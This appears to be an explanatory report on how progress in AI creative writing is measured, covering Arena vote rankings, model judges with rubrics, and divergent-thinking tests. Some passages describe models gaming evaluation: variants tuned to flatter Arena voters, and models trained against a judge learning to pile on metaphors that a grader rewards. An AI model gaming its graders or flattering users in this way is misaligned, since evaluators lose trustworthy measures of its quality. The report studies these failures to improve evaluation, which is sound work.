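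observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ)

The Persian creativity ratings have a reliability of 0.49, so even a perfect test could correlate with them at no more than 0.70. If a test with a reliability of 0.90 correlates with them at 0.40, dividing 0.40 by √(0.90 × 0.49) gives a corrected correlation of about 0.60.

The correction is legitimate when the question is how closely two underlying qualities are related and the errors are random and unrelated to each other. The reliabilities must also come from the same kind of judges and texts as the correlation, and from averages if the correlation used averages. The uncorrected 0.40 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to rely on the test as it stands, because the correction doesn't make the test more accurate.

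Researchers must also decide whether to treat differences in taste as error. Suppose a program that always gives the same painting the same score predicts one woman's ratings in Leder and colleagues' experiment with a correlation of 0.40. Correcting this figure using her agreement with herself (0.71) gives 0.47, which estimates how well the program predicts her own stable taste. Using the agreement between women (0.20) instead gives 0.89, which estimates how well it predicts the taste they share. Both calculations are valid, but quoting 0.89 for individual women would greatly overstate how well the program predicts their taste.

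Errors can also be systematic. When Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the other half on a 100-point scale. Neither the correction nor more raters of the same kind would remove this bias.

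## Ranking models by users' votes

A preference arena is a public site that ranks models by users' blind votes between pairs of answers. The best known began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or calls a draw, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 text models by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026), more than 800 times the number of judgments in the imitation contest.

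Arena's voters wrote the requests themselves, so they know better than paid readers what they wanted. New requests arrive all the time, so developers can't simply train a model on the questions in advance. But nobody selects the voters or checks that they read both answers, and a person who asks for a birthday poem may care little about literary merit.

### From votes to ratings

A raw win rate would be misleading, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore calculates Bradley-Terry ratings, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. The ratings use the same chess-style scale as the random-vote example, so if model A's rating is *d* points above model B's, then

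P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 percent of the votes, 200 points to 76 percent and 400 points to 91 percent.

LMSYS, the group that ran the site in 2024, describes the fitting method in its post *Does style matter?* Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying each strength by about 174 and adding a constant turns it into a rating on the familiar scale. The constant is arbitrary, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions.

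One number per model can't capture every pattern of votes. Suppose three models meet in pairs, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 60 times and B beats C 60 times, but A beats C only 55 times, perhaps because readers who find A's prose cold love C's. Under the formula, if A wins 60 percent of votes against B, it should win 69 percent against C. The ratings that best fit all the votes put A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C. They imply that A wins 55 percent of votes against B and 60 percent against C, when it actually won 60 and 55 percent. With hundreds of models such errors partly cancel out, but the prediction for any particular pair may still be wrong.

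Each rating also has a margin of error. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,451 and a version of Claude Opus 4.1 at 1,446, but ranked both first because the difference was within the margin of error. Models that have been on the site longer collect more votes, so since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to each vote on the most common pairings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), this change widened the margins and produced more ties.

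### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of headings and bullet points. LMSYS tried to separate this preference from the quality of the content by adding four terms to the regression:

P(left wins) = σ(*β*₁ − *β*₂ + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the strengths of the left-hand and right-hand models. Each *z* is a difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. The regression estimates the effects and the strengths together. If a model's extra wins are fully explained by its long answers, they don't raise its estimated strength.

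For each feature, the calculation divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Length is counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally good, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale would win about 56 percent of votes, equivalent to a lead of 43 points.

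Adjusting for style lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. By August 2025 the adjustment was standard for ordinary chat, but Arena left it out of the search rankings because style affected votes differently in search.

LMSYS warned that length and quality may be correlated, for example when an answer is longer because it explains its reasoning. The problem is worse for fiction. A longer story may be better because it has room to develop a character, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to length. The adjustment also doesn't correct for stylistic habits that leave length and layout unchanged, such as clichés and forced cheerfulness.

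### One year of progress

Arena sorts requests into categories and fits separate ratings for each. About one text vote in six concerns creative writing. Arena put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of that category on 22 November 2026, with 1,525 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which joined the site in November 2025, was 14th with 1,484. The gap of 41 points predicts that the newer model would win

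1 / (1 + 10^(−41/400)) ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent of votes between them. Voters would still prefer the year-old model's writing 44 times in 100. Random votes account for part of that.

The same two models can also be compared on Arena's tables for mathematics and for software and IT services, the nearest equivalent to coding. Arena gives ratings for only the top 15 places in each, so some of the gaps below are minimums.

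| Category | First place | 15th place | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1,525 | 1,482 | 1,525 (1st) | 1,484 (14th) | 41 |
| Mathematics | 1,537 | 1,504 | 1,509 (10th) | 49th | at least 5 |
| Software and IT | 1,549 | 1,527 | outside top 15 | 41st | unknown |
| All text | 1,527 | 1,493 | 1,502 (8th) | 24th | at least 9 |

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Fable 5.2 is a poor guide to progress in mathematics and software, because Fable 5.2 doesn't lead in either. Gemini 3 Pro trails the best model by 41 points in creative writing, at least 33 in mathematics and at least 22 in software. Because the last two figures are minimums, writing could have improved either more or less than mathematics and software.

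Judging by the ranks, models may have improved more slowly at writing than at mathematics or software. Thirteen entries rank above Gemini 3 Pro in creative writing, compared with 48 in mathematics and 40 in software. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month, also now ranks higher in writing (33rd) than in mathematics (68th) or software (45th). But GPT-5.1 High, another model from that month, ranks lower in writing (83rd) than in mathematics (73rd), so Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 may have been unusually good at writing for their time.

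Arena is also a weak test of progress in mathematics. If two models both solve a visitor's homework problem, the visitor can only judge which explanation is clearer or friendlier, so a model that could solve far harder problems gains little. The top 15 entries are closer together in mathematics and software than in creative writing.

Gaps in coding can be much wider when voters can try out the result, as they can in Arena's web development contest. When the contest began, two models built a small web application from the same request, and the visitor saw both running side by side (Willison, 2024). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead in Arena's code contest by 98 points, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). A lead of that size predicts that it would win 64 percent of votes when matched with the previous leader.

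Arena also ranks models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. These rankings are based on signs of success or failure during real work, including whether users download the files, try again or express disapproval. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 leads the next model by 107 points, although it is outside the top 15 in the vote on software answers. These points can't be converted into win rates or compared with the 41 points in creative writing, because the index isn't a record of votes. Still, the difference between the two rankings is a good reason to doubt that votes on chat answers measure how well a model does a programmer's job.

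### Why GPT-4.5 ranks above GPT-5 for writing

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about six months before GPT-5. It still ranks higher for creative writing than GPT-5 High and GPT-5.2 High, though not for mathematics. "High" is a setting that makes the model reason longer before answering.

| Model | Added to Arena | Creative writing | Mathematics | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | early 2025 | 71st | 160th | 135th |
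| GPT-5 High | August 2025 | 163rd | 109th | 144th |
| GPT-5.1 High | November 2025 | 83rd | 73rd | 101st |
| GPT-5.2 High | December 2025 | 145th | 74th | 114th |

Voters evidently don't always prefer a company's newer model for writing, even when they prefer it for mathematics. This fits the idea that developers make the fastest progress on work they can check. But a steady trade-off between reasoning and prose wouldn't explain why GPT-5.1 High ranks so much higher than the models released before and after it. Rankings also differ between versions of the same model, with GPT-5 Chat, which was made for conversation, ranking 138th for creative writing, 25 places above GPT-5 High.

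The reversal is also weak evidence about AI writing in general, since 14 of the top 15 entries for creative writing date from 2026, and all of them rank far above GPT-4.5. A gap of 92 places may not mean a large difference in quality either, because scores in the middle of the table are so close that a few points can separate models by many places. Expert readers might order the OpenAI models differently, as they did with the prompted passages in the imitation contest.

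### Hasty votes and draws

Surge AI complains that some leaderboards reward answers that convince people "in two seconds". The company had an interest in saying so, because it was promoting its own leaderboard, for which doctors, lawyers and engineers read every word. But the criticism is plausible, because someone who asks two models for a 1,000-word story can vote after reading only the opening paragraph of each. A model that writes striking openings and weak endings would do well with such voters.

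Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. This should catch people who click at random, but is less likely to catch someone who skims the answers and always chooses the more impressive-looking one, because those votes follow a consistent pattern. Arena also limits how often the most common requests count, which removes about 10 percent of votes, and discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering.

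Draws are hard to interpret because the voter may have found two poems equally good or equally bad, or may not have wanted to decide. A common convention counts a draw as half a win for each model. If model A wins 40 of 100 votes, model B wins 20 and the rest are draws, this convention gives A a score of 60 percent and a lead of 70 Elo points. Leaving out the draws gives A two-thirds of the votes and a lead of 120 Elo points.

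How draws are counted matters for tracking progress because draws depend on the request as well as the models. Almost any recent model can write an acceptable thank-you note, so voters may call a draw between two models that would differ greatly on a difficult story. If more requests become easy for both models, counting each draw as half a win will bring the models' ratings closer together. Some of Arena's newer votes avoid this problem because they exclude draws. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of ordinary conversations with a single model into blind comparisons, and it uses only those in which the visitor picks a winner.

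### Ratings are relative

Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a model's score depends on its match-ups with the other models in the pool. If every model became better at fiction by the same amount, the ratings would not change. The top text rating was 1,451 in October 2025 and 1,527 in November 2026, but the 76-point difference does not measure improvement because both the pool and the rules had changed.

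Even the relative order of old models can change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth in Arena's text ranking on 19 November 2025, according to HKUST Library's *Emerging AI Tools for Literature Review* (2025). A year later, it was eighth among the ten models that had been in the top ten on that date. New votes may have corrected an earlier error, but changes in users' requests or in how the ranking is calculated could also explain the drop.

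Several such changes took place in between. The converted conversations, which began to count in May 2026, contain longer and harder requests and more coding than the older votes. They also introduced two new biases among voters, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, much as LMSYS had done for length. Arena also changes its categories. In October 2025 it narrowed the coding category to exclude requests that only looked like code, and it applied the new definition to old votes.

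Comparing an old model with a new one in a single table is therefore safer than comparing top scores from different years. For this reason, the 41-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence of progress than the 76-point rise in the top text rating. Even within one table, users may have rarely or never compared two models directly, and the predicted win rate then depends on the models' results against shared opponents. Arena could check the prediction by bringing back an old model every year and collecting new votes between it and the current leader.

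### Private testing and Llama 4

Companies can submit unreleased models to Arena under code names to see how voters rate them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They objected that a company could test many versions and publish only the best result. They also argued that the largest companies received far more of the site's data than the makers of open models did, which helped the largest companies train their models to suit Arena voters' tastes.

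Testing many versions can raise a score by luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which is half the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

LMArena replied that every developer was free to test models before release. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived after release. New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, which is unlikely to repeat, but not the advantage gained by choosing the variant whose style voters like best. If the 27 variants differed in appeal by a standard deviation of 10 points, the most appealing would keep a real lead of about 20 points over the average one, without necessarily being more accurate or better written.

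The Llama 4 release showed how much such tailoring can affect a model's rank. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick was second on the leaderboard, but the version that earned that place was an experimental chat model, different from the one people could download. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released version ranked lower because it was not tuned for the arena. In November 2026 the released version ranked 260th for text overall, 24 places below a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

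LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model had been customised to appeal to voters. It changed its policies, added the downloadable model to the rankings and published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons. The winning answers were often long, chatty and full of emojis. The style adjustment accounts for length but not for emojis or enthusiasm, and a model trained on users' approval can also learn to flatter them. A company can therefore raise its model's creative-writing ranking by training it to please Arena's voters, even if the model's stories don't improve.

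## Grading writing with rubrics and model judges

Developers who can't wait weeks for Arena's visitors to vote on a new model's stories can have another model grade them. This model judge usually scores each story separately on every criterion in a list, called a rubric, and a program combines the scores into a grade. A rubric for short stories might ask whether the characters are believable, whether the prose is clear and whether the story follows the instructions. Grading this way is cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but it measures progress only if the judge gives better writing higher grades.

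### Two story benchmarks

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, built by Samuel Paech, gives each model 32 prompts and collects three answers to each, for a total of 96 pieces. The prompts focus on things models tend to do badly, such as humour, romance, unusual narrators and keeping track of where characters are. They are meant to expose differences between models, so they don't show any model at its best.

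*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading method in which a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each piece on 22 criteria, including prose quality, emotional complexity and adherence to the prompt. The scores are combined into a total between 0 and 100. In a second stage, the judge compares pieces by models with similar totals, picking a winner on each criterion and marking the margin with one to five plus signs. A program turns these results into a chess-style rating, in which wider margins count for more.

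In the original version of Lech Mazur's story benchmark, each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten randomly assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven model judges answered 16 questions about each story, and the story's score was the average of their answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* preserves the last table of these scores, which covers 50 models and dates from August 2025.

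In April 2026 Mazur replaced the grades with pairwise comparisons, which avoid two weaknesses of absolute grading. Absolute grades tend to bunch together when all the models are good. On EQ-Bench's rubric, for example, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.8, 82.9 and 82.0. A judge that would give two stories the same grade may still be able to pick the better one. Absolute grades also depend on how difficult the brief is, but Mazur's judges now compare stories written from the same ten elements.

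The drawback is that the scores, like Arena's, now depend on which models take part. Mazur's new ratings also centre on zero. Suppose three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a fourth joins that is one point better than the best of them. The average must stay at zero, so the ratings become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Each older model loses half a point even though its stories haven't changed. Epoch AI stopped updating its table because its index of model capabilities needs scores on a fixed scale.

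Comparisons work well when answers are right or wrong. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons closely matched rankings by accuracy, with correlations above 0.9 even when the judges were weak. A judge's random mistakes, like random votes on Arena, shrink a model's lead without reversing it. Suppose readers prefer a newer model's story in 60 percent of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 65 percent of the time, whichever story they prefer. The judge will pick the newer model in

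0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

of pairs. Detecting this smaller lead with 80 percent power takes about 2,200 comparisons instead of 195, which a model judge can easily supply. But if the judge's mistakes favour one model's style, more comparisons only make the wrong answer more precise.

### Position and self-preference

A model judge comparing two stories may reverse its verdict when their order is swapped. Mazur has a separate test for this, and Doroshenko reports that even the most consistent of 27 models reversed its verdict in 19.8 percent of pairs. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results, so that a reversed verdict counts as a tie. Mazur's benchmark instead estimates how much the judges favour the story shown first and subtracts that from their margins.

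A judge may also favour its own writing. *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes EQ-Bench's test for this, which compares the score a judge gives its own work with the score predicted for that work. EQ-Bench also checks whether judges favour models from their own family, how closely their scores follow Arena's ratings and how widely their scores separate the models. In its criteria, EQ-Bench asks the judge which piece better avoids clichés, verbosity and "poetic overload", to guard against other biases.

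Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own story highly may simply have written a good one. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, criticise existing measures for confusing self-preference with real quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that got a question wrong may favour an answer with the same mistake, whoever wrote it, and that this can look like self-preference. They estimate that allowing for this could remove 89.6 percent of the measurement error. The same correction isn't possible for fiction, which has no wrong answers, so the best protection is to use judges from several companies and compare their rankings. EQ-Bench's rubric scores at least show no obvious favouritism, since a Claude judge put GPT-5.2 above both newer Claude models.

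### How often model judges agree with people

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences 73 percent of the time. Judges trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78 percent. Some of that improvement may come from learning what Reddit users like, since the training and test pairs came from the same site. But the trained judges also did better at ranking newly generated stories in a separate study with human readers.

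*Beyond Correctness* introduces a harder benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts, some in English and some in Chinese. Its makers removed factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors and clear failures to follow the prompt. They also tried to match the lengths, but the preferred English texts still varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Fourteen untrained judges averaged 53.9 percent, barely better than guessing, and the best reached 68.7 percent on the English pairs. The contrast with LitBench suggests that some judges succeed by spotting errors and struggle when both texts are competent. This is a serious weakness for measuring progress, since newer models make fewer obvious errors.

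*Beyond Correctness* also tested reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences and then use to score another model's answers during training. Four that produced a score directly were right on an average of 52.7 percent of pairs. That average may be slightly wrong, because two of them have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Of three reward models that wrote out their reasoning first, one reached 81.8 percent in English and the other two only 57 and 63 percent, so writing out reasoning doesn't guarantee good judgment. Accuracy also varied greatly by genre. One reward model was right on 18.2 percent of Chinese poetry pairs and 61.5 percent of Chinese role-playing pairs.

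In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had other models judge a sample of the same pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, also covers research reports and other long documents. On creative writing, the judges agreed with people between 51 and 64 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 53 percent, lower than the much smaller Qwen3-32B, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge of fiction.

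Giving GPT-5.2 a rubric raised its agreement on creative writing from 53 to 57 percent, but rubrics barely changed agreement for most other judges. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 47 to 71 percent. Part of that increase may have come from finer scores, which produce fewer ties, because ties often counted as mistakes. Still, a larger gain on reports makes sense, because a rubric can list what a good report must cover, while a criterion like "the prose should be original" is little help to a judge that can't recognise originality.

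| Test | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Best untrained judge | 73% |
| LitBench | Trained judges | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Average of 14 untrained judges | 53.9% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Best reward model | 81.8% |
| LongJudgeBench, creative writing | Untrained judges | 51–64% |

### Following instructions and writing well

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, September 2026) compared stories that models wrote from complete instructions with stories they revised as the instructions arrived one at a time. For 30 pairs, a model judge and a human reader each chose the story that followed the instructions better and the one that was better written. Their agreement was moderate on following instructions (kappa = 0.544) but close to chance on creative quality (kappa =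 0.078).

The judge and the reader chose the same side in 19 of 30 pairs for instructions and 12 of 30 for quality, with ties allowed. The difference is plausible, since a judge can easily check whether a story contains a required phrase. But the sample is tiny, only one volunteer read each pair, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (about 46 to 78 percent for instructions and 25 to 58 percent for quality). The judge gave the same quality verdict in 83.3 percent of pairs when the stories swapped places, even though it often disagreed with the reader, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge shares a reader's taste.

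A second part of the experiment is more favourable to model judges. Three people rated 100 stories, and their average ratings correlated with the model scores at between 0.44 for originality and 0.63 for structure. The people barely agreed with one another on craft, at 0.23 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. With so little agreement, the average of their three ratings has a reliability of about 0.48, so even a perfect judge could correlate with it at only about 0.69. The model's craft scores reached 0.62. The judge may therefore have been nearly as good as this test could show, although the stories were easier to tell apart because they came from small models of very uneven quality.

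### What professional writers saw

Surge AI built its Hemingway-bench leaderboard from more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers on its own platform. The prompts included requests for bedtime stories, emails to landlords and poems in the style of the 1950s Beats. The writers gave each answer an overall score and rated eight narrower qualities, including coherence, humour and whether the answer met the user's unstated needs.

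Surge AI found that EQ-Bench's grader, then based on Claude 3.7, agreed with expert writers as little as 43 percent of the time. If every comparison had a winner, choosing at random would have produced about 50 percent agreement. But Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it benefits when automated graders look bad. It also doesn't give the number of comparisons behind the figure, and "as little as" suggests that agreement was higher in other cases.

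One example shows how a rubric can go wrong. A user asked for a story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a story that had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and its plot ended years after college. Several human judges unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's answer, but EQ-Bench's grader preferred the overwritten story, even on coherence and following instructions.

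The grader noticed the overwriting, favouring Gemini's story by two plus signs for avoiding poetic overload and one for avoiding verbosity. But it gave the other story 28 plus signs across the remaining seven criteria, so a fault that ruined the story for human readers hardly affected the result. In another example, the grader praised the organisation and transitions of a reply that was supposed to be a text message. Surge AI chose these examples, and EQ-Bench's criteria are for fiction, so the examples don't show how often the grader fails on EQ-Bench's own prompts.

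A rubric can also leave out something important. EQ-Bench scored stories from *The New Yorker* at 78.6, below all three leading models, and stories from two amateur collections at 60.9 and 45.8. The rubric therefore separates amateur from professional work, but it may not measure improvement beyond that. The criteria also include following the prompt, which may disadvantage published stories because they weren't written for the test.

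Sui and colleagues think the missing quality is tension. To measure it, they had a model read each story sentence by sentence and write 100 possible endings after each one. A second model counted how many failed to match what happened in the story. On average, 77 percent of predictions failed for *New Yorker* stories and 63 percent for stories by leading models. In the last fifth of the stories, 61 percent failed for *New Yorker* stories and 22 percent for the AI stories, so the AI stories' endings became predictable much earlier.

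The measure ranked the professional stories first, as most readers probably would, but it scores unpredictability, which isn't the same as tension. A writer could raise the score by adding an unrelated ending. When five expert readers rated the tension of six AI stories, their average ratings correlated with the measure at 0.66, but six stories are too few to establish how well it tracks tension.

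### The disagreement over GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 Medium ranks 5th of 23 in Mazur's benchmark, which uses model judges, while GPT-5.2 High ranks 145th of 425 for creative writing in Arena, which uses human votes. The two tests also differ in several other ways, so the gap may not mean that model judges and people disagree.

| | Mazur's benchmark | Arena's creative-writing ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | Medium | High |
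| Models ranked | 23 | 425 |
| Judges | Language models | Visitors to the site |
| Requests | Stories with ten required elements | Whatever creative writing visitors ask for |
| Rank of GPT-5.2 | 5th | 145th |

The ranks are closer than they seem, because 5th of 23 is in the top 22 percent and 145th of 425 is in the top 35 percent. Arena also lists many versions of the same models, and its voters may prefer the style of the medium setting. If model judges are better at checking instructions than at judging prose, a story that includes all ten required elements may also score well even if the writing is dull.

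Other tests suggest that the judges account for some of the disagreement. EQ-Bench's model judge also rated GPT-5.2 highly, whereas the professional writers in Hemingway-bench found the version offered to software developers excellent at emails and marketing copy but said it struggled with more creative tasks. GPT-5.2 therefore did better in the two tests with model judges than in the two with human judges. Model judges probably overrate its fiction, but we can't tell from the ranks by how much. Asking trained readers to compare stories from Mazur's benchmark would separate the effect of the judges from that of the prompts and settings.

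### Checking a judge before trusting a trend

A biased judge can still measure progress correctly if the bias affects old and new models equally. Suppose a judge adds half a point for every metaphor on a page. If two models use the same number of metaphors, the bonus doesn't change the difference between their scores. If the newer model uses four more per page, it gains two points over the older one even if readers see no improvement.

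Researchers should therefore test the judge on the comparison they care about. They could give trained readers pairs of stories from an old model and a new one, then check whether the judge gives the new model about as many wins as the readers do. The 30 human judgments in Singh and colleagues' comparison would be too few to detect a modest improvement. Agreement on other pairs is a poor substitute, because a judge that is right about most models can still be wrong about the newest. Researchers also need to know how often two human readers agree, since a judge that agrees with readers 70 percent of the time is impressive if readers agree with each other 72 percent of the time.

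An easier way to test a judge is to damage a good story deliberately and see whether its score falls. A researcher can shuffle the paragraphs, cut the ending or add a metaphor to every sentence. A judge that scores the story higher for its extra metaphors will also give higher scores to a model that has learned to add them.

The judge must also stay the same throughout the period being measured. Sui and colleagues found that when EQ-Bench replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge, it updated the rubric scores but not most of the ratings from pairwise comparisons, so some ratings reflected the old judge and others the new one. Evaluators who keep the old stories can regrade them all whenever the judge changes.

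### Training a model to please its judge

These checks can stop working once developers use the judge's scores to train or select models. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts and a judge picks the one it scores highest. If quality and the judge's errors vary equally and independently, that draft will on average score about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean. On average, half of that lead comes from better writing and half from errors in the draft's favour, such as a weakness scored as a strength.

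Training can make the problem worse, because the model learns to produce whatever earns high scores. If the judge scores metaphors highly, each round of training can add more of them, including ones that make no sense. Surge AI suspects that the model exploited the grader this way in the overwritten college story, but the story doesn't show that the model's developer trained it on EQ-Bench or a similar judge.

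Developers can test with a different model judge from the one used in training, but the two may share weaknesses. A better safeguard is to have trained readers compare drafts from several stages of training with drafts from the start. If the judge's scores keep rising after readers stop preferring the newer drafts, the model is only getting better at earning high scores from that judge.

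## Testing creativity: unusual ideas, novelty and variety

Psychologists tested creativity long before language models existed. Their tests usually measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different and unusual ideas from one starting point. They don't require anyone to judge whether a whole story is good. The tests take a few minutes and a program can often score them, so researchers can give them to each new model and compare its results with those of thousands of people.

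### Three tests

The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, people had six minutes to list uses for a pen. Three raters scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas (fluency) and the categories they fell into (flexibility). Someone who listed ten ways to pin up hair with a pen would score high on fluency but low on flexibility.

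The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking use a wider range of tasks, such as completing an unfinished drawing or imagining the consequences of an unlikely event. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a version for language models, in which one question is what might happen if people suddenly lost the ability to sleep. Raters look for fluency, flexibility and originality, and in older versions they also give credit for detail.

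The Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten very different nouns, usually counts only the first seven valid ones, which leaves three spares. The distance between two words on the scoring program's map of meanings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is

100 × (sum of the 21 distances) / 21

Suppose someone writes cat, dog, volcano, spoon, justice, violin and algebra. If cat and dog are 0.30 apart and every other pair is 0.85 apart (invented figures), the score is 100 × (0.30 + 20 × 0.85) / 21, or about 82.4. Replacing "dog" with a word 0.85 from all the others would raise it to 85. For comparison, people averaged 78.4 in the data used by *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*

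### Scores since 2023

The best models of 2023 already did well on the Divergent Association Task. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people. The figure depends on the model's settings and on which people take part. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-4 outscored only 72 percent of people, even at its best setting. But Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most comparisons on tests of divergent thinking.

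It is less clear that models have improved since 2023. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave the Divergent Association Task to 14 models 100 times each in February 2025 and found no evidence of progress. GPT-4o outscored 43 percent of people on average, whereas GPT-4 outscored 83 percent in a 2023 study.

GPT-4o was a poor representative of the newer models, though. In the same data, GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the average percentage of people each model outscored, with and without the name of the test in the prompt.

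| Model | Prompt names the test | Prompt doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 75 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points higher when the prompt named the test. Naming the test also cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 25 points to 4. A small difference in wording between two studies could therefore be mistaken for progress or decline between two generations of models.

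On the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects, all 14 models beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses matched the top tenth of people. The models' originality scores averaged 3.67, compared with 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023. Haase and colleagues count this as no improvement because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). But the 2023 average came from only five objects, so even a real gain could easily have fallen short of significance.

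Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person on the Divergent Association Task, but none reached the average for the top half of people. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The researchers picked the top half by their scores on the same test, so good luck raised that group's average, while a model's average includes its unlucky attempts. Newer versions of GPT-4 did not consistently beat older ones, and GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than GPT-4.

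Results from 2026 are mixed too. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 55 models in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, so newer models can still do better. However, Hou and colleagues found that the largest commercial and open models led models small enough to run locally by about 15 percent in creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking.

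*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models of very different sizes, including GPT-5.4. Larger models scored higher up to a point, but the fitted curve peaks at just under 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and then falls. The fall may not be real, because this type of curve always has a turning point and the sizes of the closed models were guesses. The study also compared models by size rather than age, so it shows only that making models bigger is unlikely to raise these scores much further.

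Professional judgments of short ideas also suggest modest progress. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 blind comparisons of insights and campaign ideas from 16 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed the newer models, but the ratings imply that the best model would beat the worst only about 61 percent of the time.

### Whether the tests measure creativity

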